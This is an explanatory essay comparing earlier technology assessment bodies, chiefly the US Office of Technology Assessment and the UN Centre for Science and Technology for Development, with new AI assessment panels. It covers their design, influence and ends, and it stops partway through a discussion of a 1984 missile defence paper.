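# What happened to earlier international technology assessment bodies, and what their records suggest for AI

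## What is a technology assessment body, and what counts as success?

A technology assessment body reviews what is known about a technology's likely effects, good and bad, so that a government or parliament can decide what to do about it. The United States Congress created the best-known early one, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972. Governments later set up similar bodies to review environmental change, and since 2023 they have begun to do so for artificial intelligence.

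The older bodies had very different outcomes. Governments founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and its first report, published in 1990, contributed to the UN climate treaty of 1992. OTA produced about 750 assessments and other papers before Congress ended its funding in 1995. The UN Centre for Science and Technology for Development (the UN Centre), which dated from 1979, was merged into another UN department in 1992. All three had an official mandate to inform political decisions, so the mandate cannot alone explain why their outcomes differed.

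### Where the term came from

The phrase "technology assessment" comes from the US Congress of the late 1960s. According to Kunkle's history of OTA's origins, *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (1995), the idea was first announced in 1966 by Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a House subcommittee on science, research and development. Daddario worried that new technology was damaging the environment, and that Congress had to vote on large technical programmes with little to go on except testimony from the executive agencies that wanted the money. Charles Mosher, the subcommittee's senior Republican, told the House that its members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by those agencies. Kunkle judges that the second worry did more to get OTA created. This matters for evaluating the office, because legislators who wanted a counterweight to the president would judge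 it differently from environmentalists who wanted an early-warning system.

Technology assessment has no single authoritative definition, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a history by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. The definitions share a common core, which is an organised study of a technology's likely good and bad effects, meant to inform public decisions. Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. Daddario's 1967 statement sorted the consequences into desirable, undesirable and uncertain ones, and called assessment "an aid to, and not a substitute for, judgment". *Defining early health technology assessment* (Goodman, 2025) quotes another early definition, which emphasises effects that are "unintended, indirect, or delayed". *Technology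 assessment in developing countries* (2025), by the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, traces the practice back to the 1920s under other names.

The economist Larry Ruff told Daddario's subcommittee in 1970 that technology assessment was "conceptually impossible", because societies are too interconnected for anyone to trace the effects of a technology even in hindsight. He wanted Congress to charge polluters a fee and leave the rest to the market. His objection is serious for a body that promises to predict, but weaker for one that sets out what researchers already know and what the options are. Daddario replied that Congress was going to vote on complicated programmes anyway and needed to understand what they implied, which is closer to the second, more modest role.

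Assessments were also less ambitious in practice. In 1975 the lawyer Ronald May told the American Bar Association about a survey in which about nine in ten assessments had begun with an existing problem, and only one in ten with a new technology whose effects somebody wanted to foresee. The time horizon is usually short as well. The United Nations, in *Technology foresight and technology assessment for sustainable development* (2025), puts it at three to five years for studies of a particular technology. Studies that look decades ahead are called technology foresight, though methods from each field are increasingly used in the other.

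### Research, advice and regulation

Strictly speaking, the IPCC assesses climate change rather than a technology, but it belongs in the comparison because it does the same kind of work. The most useful general definition of an assessment comes from scholars of environmental assessment. Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define assessments as "formal efforts to assemble selected knowledge" and make it public in a form that helps people decide. By "formal" they mean that an outsider can easily identify who issued the assessment, who took part and what they produced.

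Researchers produce new findings, while assessors mostly weigh findings that already exist. In OTA's founding law, Congress barred the office from running laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. But some assessors also commission new studies.

An adviser can speak to a minister in private, whereas assessors publish. Advisers also usually make recommendations, while assessment bodies differ on whether to do so. OTA's designers wanted its reports to inform debate in Congress without recommending a specific policy. Many international assessments do recommend joint action, according to *Knowledge and Diplomacy* (2002), a National Research Council study of science advice in the UN.

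Technology assessment also differs from its third neighbour, regulation. A regulator applies existing rules and decides whether a company may sell a product, but an assessor has no such power. While Daddario's subcommittee was still holding hearings on the proposal for OTA, critics in industry called the idea "technology arrestment", and Daddario had to insist that the committee did not intend to create another form of rule-making. The review *Environmental Applications of GM Microorganisms* describes technology assessment as opening up new issues for public scrutiny, whereas a process based on established regulations tends to close them down.

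### Three forms of assessment body

The first form is an office that serves one legislature. It has a permanent staff, answers to a board of legislators and takes most of its questions from them. OTA, the original, was a national body, but it belongs in an international comparison because other countries copied it. Britain, France and Germany set up similar offices for their parliaments, the German one in 1990, and the European Parliament set up its own. The staff of such an office hear directly from the legislators who will vote on the matter, but those legislators can also close the office in a single budget round.

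An expert panel consists of specialists who serve in their personal capacity, even when governments or international agencies choose them. It can be small and quick. No government can veto its text, but none has committed itself to the findings either. The Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases (AGGG), which preceded the IPCC, was an expert panel, as is the newest body in the comparison, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025.

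The members of an intergovernmental panel are governments, which commission the reports and accept them at the end. Scientists write the reports, usually in working groups that each take one part. Government delegates must then agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers, the short text at the front. This line-by-line approval is slow and gives reluctant governments a chance to water down the wording, but it also makes the result hard for governments to disown, because each has already agreed to it.

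The UN Centre fits none of these neatly. It was a staff unit inside the UN Secretariat that worked for a committee of governments, with a separate committee of experts alongside. The 1979 conference that led to it focused at least as much on transferring technology to poorer countries as on assessing it.

### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

The most influential explanation of why decision-makers use some assessments and ignore others comes from a group of researchers around Harvard, who picked out three qualities: salience (their word for relevance), credibility and legitimacy. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) gives the fullest account of them.

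An assessment has credibility when its users think the science is sound. Few ministers can check the science themselves, so they judge it by who wrote the assessment, how the authors worked and whether the organisation has been right before.

An assessment is relevant when it answers a question its users face, in time for them to act. The Global Biodiversity Assessment of the 1990s lacked relevance. It was meant for the member governments of the biodiversity treaty, but its scientists chose questions those governments had little interest in, and the governments largely ignored it.

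An assessment has legitimacy when its users think the process was fair and considered their interests and circumstances. Participants from developing countries challenged the early IPCC's legitimacy because so few scientists from those countries took part.

All three are judgments that users make, so the same report can do well with one government and badly with another. One of the case studies that Clark and colleagues collected starts from the fact that global assessments of climate and biodiversity had far less influence in India than in richer countries.

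Cash and colleagues argue that an assessment needs some minimum of all three, and that efforts to raise one often lower another. If officials help to frame the questions, the answers will probably be more relevant, but the science may look political. Shutting officials out protects the scientists' credibility but leaves them guessing what people want to know. The organisers of a US national climate assessment dealt with this by first gathering regional groups to settle the questions, then handing the analysis to a narrower set of experts.

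This scheme is a plausible reading of a few dozen histories at most, and Clark and colleagues say that they set out to develop propositions, not to test them. They also regard the three qualities as necessary for influence but not sufficient. If we conclude that a report lacked relevance because governments ignored it, no case could ever count against the scheme. Evidence for each quality has to come from somewhere other than the outcome, such as complaints about who took part or requests from officials for further work.

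### Surviving and influencing policy

People often confuse a technology assessment body's survival with its influence on policy. A body survives if it keeps its mandate and funding, and it influences policy if its work changes decisions. OTA's assessments helped shape laws on energy, health care, the environment and national security, at least according to the Congressional Research Service, but Congress still closed it. A committee can also meet every year for decades without influencing any decision.

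It is easier to observe whether an assessment body survives than whether it has influence. Clark and colleagues began by counting only changes in policy and behaviour that would not otherwise have happened. They found that this missed too much, because assessments often work slowly and indirectly. So they widened the measure to include changes in who takes part in a debate, what those people believe and want, and how they frame the problem. The wider measure is fairer to slow effects, but it also makes it easier to find influence wherever one looks. Politics may also explain an assessment's influence. In the same collection, Stacy VanDeveer traces the growing influence of acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe largely to changes in the political setting, not in the assessments.

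Endings need similar care. International organisations frequently fail to endure, yet scholars have studied their creation far more than their termination, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni points out in *What kills international organisations?* For assessment bodies, four kinds of ending cover the cases here:

- Defunding. The sponsor stops paying, as Congress did with OTA. Congress never repealed OTA's founding law, so the office still exists on paper. In 2019 the House of Representatives voted $6 million to revive it, and the final spending act left the money out.
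- Merger. A parent organisation moves the work into a larger unit. This happened to the UN Centre, though the date depends on which step one counts. The UN absorbed the Centre into a department in 1992, while the National Research Council dates its abolition to 1993, when UNCTAD took over support for the new commission that replaced the Centre's committees. That commission was still meeting in 2025.
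- Lapse. Nobody formally closes the body, but its sponsors stop convening it. The AGGG went this way once governments had the IPCC.
- Completion. The members deliver the report they promised and disband, which is no sign of failure.

The table describes the cases in these terms. Two were single studies with a fixed end, one on the nuclear fuel cycle and one on farming. The International AI Safety Report is a series of expert reports on general-purpose AI that began at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England.

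| Body | Dates | Owner | Form | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA | 1972 law; funding 1974–1995 | US Congress | Office serving one legislature | Defunding |
| International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation | 1977–1980 | Participating governments | Intergovernmental study | Completion |
| UN Centre | 1979–1992 | UN Secretariat | Staff unit serving a committee of governments | Merger |
| AGGG | Mid-1980s to 1990 | Two UN agencies and an international council of scientists | Expert panel | Lapse |
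| IPCC | 1988 onwards | Member governments | Intergovernmental panel | Still at work |
| Ozone panels | Late 1980s onwards | Countries in the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty | Expert panels | Still at work |
| International assessment of agricultural science and technology (IAASTD) | 2005–2008 | World Bank, UN agencies and governments | Mixed: governments, experts and civil society | Completion |
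| International AI Safety Report | 2023 onwards | Governments at the Bletchley summit | Expert panel | Still at work |
| UN AI Panel | 2025 onwards | UN General Assembly | Expert panel | Still at work |

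## What did the UN Centre for Science and Technology for Development do, and why was it dissolved?

From the mid-1980s the UN Centre, a staff unit of the UN Secretariat in New York, published bulletins about how new technologies might affect developing countries. Technology assessment was only part of its job. Governments created it mainly to support the committee that would direct a large international fund for science in poorer countries, but most of the money never came.

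### The Vienna conference and its fund

In 1974 the UN General Assembly adopted a programme for a New International Economic Order, meaning rules on trade, finance and technology more favourable to developing countries than the existing ones. Two years later it authorised a world conference on science and technology. *Reflections on the United Nations Conference on Science and Technology for Development* is a useful insider account by Sagasti, a Peruvian science-policy specialist who became vice-chairman of the expert group that designed the fund. He describes a preparation that drifted for two years. The conference secretariat mostly collected national and regional papers with few ideas of substance, and serious bargaining began only a few months before the opening. Sagasti had worked for the fund and was bitter about its failure, so his view of who was to blame needs some caution. Later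 UN reports confirm his main point, that the money did not arrive.

More than 4,000 people from 142 countries and 60 international organisations came to Vienna in August 1979. Delegates argued over single adjectives and, at one point, over whether to capitalise "financing system". But they agreed on a Vienna Programme of Action with three goals: to strengthen the scientific capacity of developing countries, to change the pattern of scientific relations between rich and poor countries, and to give the UN a larger role in both.

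Sagasti thought that the conference's real achievement was a change of ideas. At a UN conference in Geneva in 1963, a prominent scientist had compared the technology of the rich countries to a supermarket where poor countries could find solutions. By 1979 delegates accepted that a technology is appropriate only for a particular economy, society and environment. That is also the best argument for technology assessment in a developing country, because a government that cannot trust that what works in Germany will work at home needs someone to check before it buys.

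In December 1979 the Assembly set up the machinery. The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Conference on Science and Technology for Development* (1979) is the resolution that created four connected things:

- An Intergovernmental Committee, open to every member state, which would meet once a year and set policy. The Assembly wanted governments to send senior people.
- An expert Advisory Committee, adapted from an older one, to answer the governments' questions.
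- An Interim Fund, with a target of at least $250 million for 1980 and 1981.
- The UN Centre, as a separate unit of the Secretariat under an Assistant Secretary-General, to act as the committee's staff. The Assembly abolished an existing Office for Science and Technology and gave most of its posts and budget to the Centre.

The $250 million was a compromise between three positions. The Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, wanted a new, separate financing system with $2 billion by 1985, roughly 0.05 per cent of the rich countries' expected output, and $4 billion by 1990. It also wanted compulsory contributions in proportion to each rich country's trade advantage in high-technology goods. Western governments would accept only voluntary payments through the UN Development Programme, the UN's main aid agency. The socialist countries wanted no new mechanism and offered contributions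 in kind.

Compulsory contributions mattered more than the size of the target, because only they would have made the fund's income predictable. The Group of 77 gave way on compulsory payment, first at Vienna and again when the permanent system was designed, and expected the rich countries to pay voluntarily in return. By the end of 1983 the fund had received less than $40 million, $22 million of it in the first year. According to Sagasti, two senior American delegates had helped settle the $250 million target in private talks, but the United States then contributed nothing.

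He also describes the Vienna talks as friendly, which complicates the usual story of North-South confrontation. Rich countries won concessions on the programme, the institutions and the money, in apparent good faith, and then did not keep their side of the deal. He concludes that neither confrontation nor compromise worked for developing countries.

### A unit with a weak position

Within the Secretariat, the UN Centre spent its first three years on what Sagasti calls "bureaucratic battles" to earn its "right to exist". The Assembly had asked it to help coordinate the science and technology work of the whole UN system, but it could not instruct the large agencies, which already did such work and had far more money. The UN's food and agriculture agency told the Intergovernmental Committee in 1989 that its efforts predated the Vienna conference by more than twenty years. UNESCO, the UN's science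 and education agency, had spent about $500 million on science and technology since the conference. In 1991 the chairman of the inter-agency task force admitted that agencies often came to coordination meetings with no wish to be coordinated.

The Centre's patron, the Intergovernmental Committee, was also weak. Sagasti writes that by 1983 it had become "a rather ineffective body" and that high-level officials were "conspicuously absent" from it, as one would expect of a committee whose main task was to direct a fund with almost no money. Shortly before the Vienna conference, Sagasti had circulated a spoof set of recommendations, one of which called for a low-level UN body "with no policy or operational functions, and without financing". He felt that the real outcome had come to resemble the spoof.

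### The Advance Technology Alert System

The Centre's technology assessment work came from a single item in the 1979 resolution. The seventh of the committee's eight tasks was to arrange for the early identification and assessment of new technologies that might help or harm development. Hardly anyone at the Vienna conference had cared about this, which Sagasti blames on a weak background paper, uninterested delegations and a working group cut off from the main negotiation. He considered this neglect a serious shortcoming of the programme, and wanted the UN to study systematically the economic and social consequences of advances in fields such as microelectronics and biotechnology.

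In June 1983 the committee set up the Advance Technology Alert System, at a time when OTA was the best-known model for such work. The Centre's executive director later explained that staff chose a cluster of technologies that could affect a country's economic and social life, then invited experts inside and outside the UN to write about the state of the art and, more importantly, the effects on development. The Centre published the results as a bulletin.

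The United Nations published the second, third and fourth issues. The second ran to 147 pages and dealt with automation based on microelectronics. The third gathered 39 contributions on new information technologies. The fourth consisted of 23 papers on how to run an alert system, from a workshop held in West Berlin in December 1985.

These were sensible topics. Automation could remove the advantage of cheap labour, and several governments worried that new synthetic materials would replace the metals and other commodities they exported. The format was less suitable. Thirty-nine articles by different experts do not amount to a joint finding that a minister could quote, and a busy official would have had to weigh them without help. OTA and the later climate and ozone panels all produced some form of agreed text, but the bulletins, as far as their contents show, did not.

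There is little evidence that the bulletins were used. They had subscribers, and in 1989 many delegates praised the system as a valuable tool for developing countries. One delegate from a developed country replied that its professional quality was too low, that it should become a proper scientific journal, and that somebody needed to find out what subscribers did with it. None of the delegates whose remarks the committee recorded named a law, purchase or programme that a bulletin had changed. There may have been some, since this kind of influence is hard to trace and the delegates were not asked for examples, but a review after six years was the natural occasion to mention one.

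The bulletins also competed with the work of the UN's industrial development agency. UNIDO (1989) ran its own programme on genetic engineering, microelectronics, new materials and marine technology, which covered many of the same subjects. It could also offer training and practical projects, including an international centre for genetic engineering, so a ministry that wanted help with biotechnology had little reason to start with a bulletin from New York.

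### The reviews of 1989 and 1991

The Intergovernmental Committee reviewed the whole Vienna programme in August 1989. Its chairman, Celso Lafer of Brazil, wrote in the foreword to the United Nations' *Report of the Intergovernmental Committee on Science and Technology for Development* (1989) that there was "near unanimity" that the hopes of 1979 were largely unfulfilled, but delegates disagreed about why. Malaysia's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77, pointed to how little money the industrialised countries had provided. France, speaking for the European Community, thought the programme had treated science too much in isolation and neglected education and investment. Venezuela's science minister blamed the world economy, a lack of political will, and developing countries' own failure to see how much science mattered.

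Some of the criticism of the Centre came from the countries it was meant to help. A delegate from one developing country complained that it covered too many subjects and had spent its resources mainly on missions, international meetings and internal UN coordination. He wanted deeper work on five topics, including biotechnology and computers. Several years earlier, Sagasti had also advised the Centre to narrow its focus. The executive director defended the Centre by saying it had very little money and few staff.

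The committee nonetheless decided to give the Centre a bigger role in technology assessment. It would choose subjects already on the General Assembly's agenda and give the Assembly an assessment of each. The Centre would become the UN's focal point for such work, and the bulletins would continue "within existing resources". The executive director argued that the Assembly debated matters like global warming and the ozone layer without independent assessments, which left many delegations at a disadvantage. The Assembly adopted the committee's recommendations that October.

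The new role was a good idea, but it came late. Governments had founded the IPCC the year before, and the countries in the ozone treaty had set up their own panels. Other bodies were already working on the two examples the executive director chose, with scientists doing the research and governments negotiating a response. The new role also came without new money. The Alert System relied mainly on voluntary contributions, and the executive director had promised that the Centre would not grow.

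Donors were meanwhile losing patience with the institutions around the Centre. The fund's director reported that the fund could freely spend only about $1 million of the $10 million pledged, and that about half of this $1 million had come from 38 developing countries. The Nordic countries, which had strongly backed the fund, said its existence could rightly be questioned. One Western delegate suggested that the Intergovernmental Committee could merge with another committee or meet once every four or five years. Another thought the UN's Economic and Social Council could take over the committee's work "without adversely affecting the integrity of the Centre". So the rich countries complained mainly about the committee and the fund, and few of the Centre's critics opposed it openly.

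At the committee's next session, in April and May 1991, an officer-in-charge rather than an executive director spoke for the Centre. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Intergovernmental Committee on Science and Technology for Development* (1991), he told governments that nearly a decade of talks on a self-sustaining fund had failed and that such a fund no longer looked possible. The Centre instead proposed a looser "coalition of resources" from willing donors. Its most active work by then was in individual countries. Staff were running policy discussions in Jordan, Nepal, Thailand and Tanzania about what technology each country needed, and Germany was paying for six more.

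Delegates still supported the Alert System, although one from a developed country wanted it to go beyond "satisfying curiosity" and help countries do their own assessments. The committee also connected its work to a negotiation for once, by sending the Centre's report on environmentally sound technologies to the governments preparing the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. But the summit had its own secretariat, and the Centre's report was one of many contributions.

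Nobody at the session seems to have expected the Centre to be dissolved. The committee planned an extra meeting in 1992 to fill 14 seats on the Advisory Committee, and chose a theme for its next regular session in 1993. The Centre planned to evaluate its country projects in early 1993 and then write a manual for other governments.

### How the Centre ended

The Centre disappeared in four steps over about two years, none of which was a decision about technology assessment.

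1. On 13 May 1991, ten days after the committee's session closed, the General Assembly adopted principles for reorganising all its economic and social work. The United Nations reaffirmed them in 1992 and 1993.
2. In early 1992 a new Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, merged the Centre and several other units into a new Department of Economic and Social Development. He also abolished the post of Director-General for Development, the senior official to whom the Centre's head had reported.
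3. On 13 April 1992 the Assembly adopted resolution 46/235, the UN General Assembly's *Restructuring and revitalization of the United Nations* (1992). It replaced the Intergovernmental Committee and its expert advisers with a Commission on Science and Technology for Development under the Economic and Social Council. In the draft from the United Nations, the commission had 53 elected members with four-year terms, and small panels could study particular questions between its sessions.
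4. In 1993 Boutros-Ghali broke up the new department. UNCTAD, which is based in Geneva, took over the science and technology work and became the commission's secretariat.

The General Assembly created the Centre in 1979 as an "organizationally distinct entity", and in 1989 several governments asked that it keep its autonomy. But it was part of the Secretariat, so a Secretary-General who was merging departments could merge it too. An assessment body with its own treaty or member governments would have been harder to absorb.

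### Why it ended

General UN cutbacks explain the timing of the Centre's dissolution better than anything the Centre did. The United States, the largest contributor, began withholding part of its dues in the mid-1980s, and in 1986 the General Assembly told the Secretariat to cut its staff by about 15 per cent. Boutros-Ghali's merger also absorbed the UN's main departments for economic research and technical cooperation, which had nothing to do with the Vienna programme. The Centre would quite possibly have lost its independence even if it had been widely admired.

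The UN Centre on Transnational Corporations is a useful check on this. The UN set it up in the mid-1970s to study multinational companies and support governments negotiating a code of conduct for them. Like the science and technology centre, it was part of the effort to build a new economic order and depended on a North-South bargain that failed. Governments gave up on the code in 1992. The Centre was better known and more productive than the science and technology centre, and its research on foreign investment had few rivals. Boutros-Ghali still merged it into the same department in 1992, and its staff moved to UNCTAD in 1993.

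A stronger neighbouring centre was closed in the same way, which counts against the simplest explanation, that the science and technology centre was closed because its work was poor. Both centres faced retrenchment and North-South deadlock, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of these two causes. The causes could also be linked, since an official looking for units to merge would naturally start with those whose negotiations had collapsed.

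The two centres differ more in what happened to their publications afterward. In 1991 the corporations centre had started an annual *World Investment Report*. UNCTAD kept it going, and it became a standard source of figures on foreign investment, which companies, finance ministries and journalists wanted every year. The Alert System also moved to UNCTAD, and its publications continued for a while. The UN had already begun to replace "alert" with "assessment" in the title, as in *Advanced Technology Assessment System* (1992). The eleventh volume, UNCTAD's *New approaches to science and technology cooperation and capacity building* (1998), ran to 417 pages. The series seems to have ended with the twelfth volume in 2000.

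The restructuring ended the Centre's independence, but a lack of demand probably decided what became of its work. The lack of money and the lack of an audience, usually listed as separate explanations, were closely connected. If the fund had received $250 million, the Intergovernmental Committee would have had to decide every year which technologies and countries to support. Senior officials would have had a reason to attend its meetings, and the Centre's assessments could have informed those decisions. Without the fund, the Centre was alerting governments to technologies in general, and no one had to act by a particular date.

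One could reasonably object that the Centre perhaps did have an audience, but one without money, since the governments that most valued it were poor and had most of the votes in the Assembly. The 1989 and 1991 records give this some support. The Group of 77 consistently praised the Centre, and governments asked to join its country projects. But they mostly valued and wanted help with their own science policies and cheaper access to technology. Few asked the UN for more or better assessments. The closest request was to turn the committee into the Assembly's technology assessor, and that idea came largely from the Centre's own management and a panel of outside experts.

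### What survives

The Commission on Science and Technology for Development still meets every year in Geneva. It is a forum for governments, and technology assessment was not among its main concerns for most of its history.

Between 2021 and 2023 UNCTAD ran pilot technology assessments in Africa, with workshops in Seychelles, Zambia and South Africa, where the subject was equipment to make hydrogen from renewable power. Staff presented the work at the commission's meetings and revised their method after the pilots. In 2024 UNCTAD took up the idea of a multilateral system for technology foresight and assessment, similar to what the committee had asked the Centre for in 1989. The commission then made foresight and assessment one of its two priority themes for 2024–25.

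UNCTAD's step-by-step guide to technology assessment relies mainly on European and North American examples, because sub-Saharan Africa and most other developing countries have so little experience of it. UNCTAD's 2025 paper for the commission on the new theme also found that many developing countries had minimal capacity to do it. The Alert System began in 1983 to fill this gap. Since the gap remains, the system left few working institutions behind, whatever it taught its readers.

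Ban Ki-moon also set up a Scientific Advisory Board for the Secretary-General in 2013. It lapsed when his term ended in 2016, and António Guterres created a new one in 2023.

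## How did the US Office of Technology Assessment work, and what did it change?

OTA served committees that wrote laws and budgets every year, whereas the committee the UN Centre served had almost no money to allocate. Most OTA reports went to people who had asked for them. Only a few can be traced to a law or a spending decision, and OTA's directors never found a good way to measure how useful the office was.

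### Why Congress wanted its own advice

Members of Congress from both parties complained about depending on the executive agencies well before Daddario proposed an assessment office. In 1963 George Miller, the California Democrat who chaired the House science committee, said that its members had to take a great deal "on faith". That August Senator Edward Bartlett of Alaska introduced a bill for a congressional science office, but it never reached the Senate floor. Even President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, told Daddario's subcommittee that Congress could no longer keep up with the executive branch.

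Congress still took nine years to act. As Kunkle recounts, a 1964 staff study favored making better use of the National Academy of Sciences and hiring more technically trained staff. Disputes over a supersonic airliner and an antiballistic missile system followed, and trust in the presidency fell. The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, a 2004 history of the office, attributes the final push to this mistrust. The Johnson administration had misled Congress about Vietnam, and the Nixon administration also had credibility problems.

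Members were almost as wary of giving power to a new office. In the 1972 debate Delbert Latta, an Ohio Republican, objected that a committee report had described OTA's board as a "policymaking body", and the bill's manager immediately conceded that the phrase was a bad choice. Kunkle concludes that Congress controlled OTA so tightly that it became much more an information service answering requests than an independent early-warning system. So the environmental half of Daddario's original idea had largely disappeared before the office opened.

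### What the 1972 Act set up

President Nixon signed the Technology Assessment Act in October 1972, and OTA opened in early 1974. A Technology Assessment Board of six senators and six representatives governed it, with three from each party in each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate every two years. The Board set policy and could issue subpoenas. It appointed a director for up to six years and could dismiss the director early. The director sat on the Board without a vote.

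OTA also had an outside advisory council, made up of ten members of the public and the heads of Congress's audit office and research service. The council could review OTA's work when the Board asked. Daddario later testified that the bill's drafters had invented the council in "a hurried effort" and left its role "ill-defined".

Only a congressional committee chair, the Board, or the director after consulting the Board could start an assessment. A chair could do so on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The rule tied most studies to a committee that could act on them. But it favoured the majority party, which held all the chairs, so in practice OTA also sought the senior minority member's support.

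The Board was split evenly between the parties, but the office still ran into trouble. In the early years Board members placed their own aides on OTA's staff. Daddario, OTA's first director, resigned abruptly in May 1977. A week later a Republican left the Board, complaining that its chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, had made OTA a "one-man operation". Kennedy denied trying to monopolise the office, and Daddario denied being forced out.

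The next director, Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, insisted on doing the hiring and firing himself. According to Peterson, when one senator threatened to cut the budget in half, he replied that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organisation. Peterson got his way, and John Gibbons, a physicist who took over in 1979, inherited a staff that no longer owed their jobs to individual legislators. The New Atlantis dates OTA's best years to Gibbons's time as director.

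Congress gave OTA $2 million for fiscal year 1974 and $21.3 million for 1995 ($8.6 million and $33.4 million in 2019 dollars). Its inflation-adjusted funding peaked in 1992. The Congressional Research Service found no consistent count of OTA's staff, but Congress capped permanent employees at 130 from fiscal 1978 and at 143 from 1985. Temporary staff and contractors brought the total to around 200 in the early 1990s. OTA released roughly 750 publications, of which only a few hundred were book-length assessments. The rest were background papers, memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings.

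### From request to release

In the mid-1980s a full OTA assessment took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000, according to *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984). The paper, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, is critical of OTA. But it is one of the most detailed descriptions of how the office operated, and it broadly agrees with OTA's own account, which survives as Princeton University's *The Assessment Process*.

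Before a study was formally requested, OTA's staff asked committee staff what they expected to need and suggested topics. If a committee liked a suggestion, its chair formally requested the study. A Senate aide told Warner that OTA was continually "lobbying" legislators for requests. This was a sensible way to find questions that Congress cared about, but a count of requests therefore overstates how much of the demand came from Congress.

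A screening committee inside OTA then considered how Congress would use the results, who had a stake in the question, and whether the office had the money and people. The director took proposals to the Board, which met about four times a year, usually for less than an hour. The Board normally approved them by acclamation, after OTA's staff and the Board members' aides had settled any disagreements.

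The core team for a study was small, typically a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant. OTA gave each major study an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, labour and consumer groups. For a 1993 study of the cost of developing drugs, the panel included economists, activists and drug company officials. Panels met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. OTA did not ask them to agree, and kept full responsibility for the conclusions.

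OTA's panels did not have to reach consensus, so members could disagree openly, and the staff learned where objections would come from. A panel that must agree can end up with only the statements that nobody minds. The drawback of OTA's approach was that no panel member had signed the report, so none had a duty to defend it.

Contractors analysed data and wrote case studies. In the 1970s they also wrote many of the reports, but OTA's own staff later did most of the drafting. OTA sent each draft to as many as 100 outside reviewers. The project team decided which criticisms to accept, but the director had to see a memo listing the major ones with OTA's replies. The Board received the same memo and usually took about two weeks to authorise the report's release. OTA then sent the report to the committee that had requested it, sent a summary to every member of Congress, and published the report.

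An OTA report set out policy options with their advantages and drawbacks, but recommended none of them. A leading congressman complained to the *New York Times* that Congress needed "clear strategic advice" instead. But a recommendation would have put OTA on one side of a vote, possibly against half its Board. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, has also argued that many members of Congress want someone they trust to explain the choices, rather than an expert body to tell them what to do.

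### Three studies and their effects

The polygraph study is probably the best-known case of OTA influencing a law. In 1983 a congressional committee asked OTA whether lie detectors work. The staff reviewed existing research and did no experiments of their own. They found that in criminal investigations the test detects deception better than chance, but with a considerable error rate, and that research did not support its use for screening personnel. In 1988 Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limits employers' use of the test. According to The New Atlantis, Congress based the law "in no small part" on OTA's findings. This is plausible, since the Act restricts much the same use that OTA had found research did not support. But the Act came five years after the study, so the report can hardly have been enough by itself.

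The effect on spending is easier to see in a 1994 report on the Social Security Administration, which planned to spend more than $1 billion over five years replacing its mainframe computers. OTA judged the upgrade sound but thought the agency had not worked out how the new equipment would improve its service to the public. According to The New Atlantis, Congress used OTA's options to save several hundred million dollars. That is many times OTA's annual budget. Some of the credit belongs to Congress's audit office, which had already pointed out problems with the plan.

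The 1993 drug study had much less visible effect on policy, though it was at least as good. Congressional committees had worried about drug prices for more than 30 years. OTA's report described the industry's costs and risks in detail without siding with the companies or their critics. It also found that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, had no mechanism to protect the public's investment when companies developed drugs from its research. Researchers have cited the study widely since. The New Atlantis calls it a landmark but does not connect it with any change in the law. In 1995, the NIH dropped a clause that had asked its industrial partners to charge reasonable prices.

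These three cases suggest that firm findings and a Congress ready to act mattered more than the quality of the report. The polygraph and computer studies dealt with fairly narrow questions, and Congress could act on each with a single decision. Drug pricing involved a powerful industry and no agreed remedy. Three cases are too few to establish this, though, and The New Atlantis chose them to show OTA's range, not as a representative sample. It also says many OTA reports were forgettable.

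### The 1984 missile defence paper

In March 1983 President Reagan announced a research programme with the "ultimate goal of eliminating the threat posed by strategic nuclear missiles". It became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called "Star Wars". OTA expected questions from Congress and hired Ashton Carter, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had once worked for the office and became defence secretary three decades later. His contract was for $29,700, just under the $30,000 that the director could spend without the Board's approval. In November 1983 Senators Larry Pressler, a Republican, and Paul Tsongas, a Democrat, asked OTA to publish Carter's paper in time for a Foreign Relations Committee hearing the following April.

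The paper skipped most of the usual procedure because OTA classed it as a background paper, which needed no advisory panel or Board vote. Board members received it on 23 April 1984, and Pressler released it the next day.

*Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) examined the most ambitious part of the plan, destroying Soviet missiles in their boost phase, the few minutes while their engines are still burning. A missile is then hot, easy to see and fairly fragile, and it still carries all its warheads (ten in Carter's main example). But the engines of a large American missile burned for only about three minutes, and those of the big Soviet SS-18 for about five. In that time the defence would have to find and hit its targets from space, over Soviet territory. The candidate weapons included lasers in orbit, lasers on the ground with mirrors in space, X-ray lasers powered by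 nuclear explosions, and particle beams. Nobody had yet built any of them to the required specification, even in a laboratory.

No detailed design existed for Carter to analyse, so he relied on features that any such system would share, especially the ways the Soviet Union could respond. Studies for the Pentagon had shown that a missile of similar size, carrying a quarter less payload, could finish burning in under a minute while still inside the atmosphere, where some beams cannot reach. The Soviet Union could also build more missiles, add decoys or attack the defensive satellites. It could generally do these things with existing technology and at a fairly low cost, while the cost of the defence was unknown and probably high. The future beam weapons that the defence depended on would also be good at destroying it.

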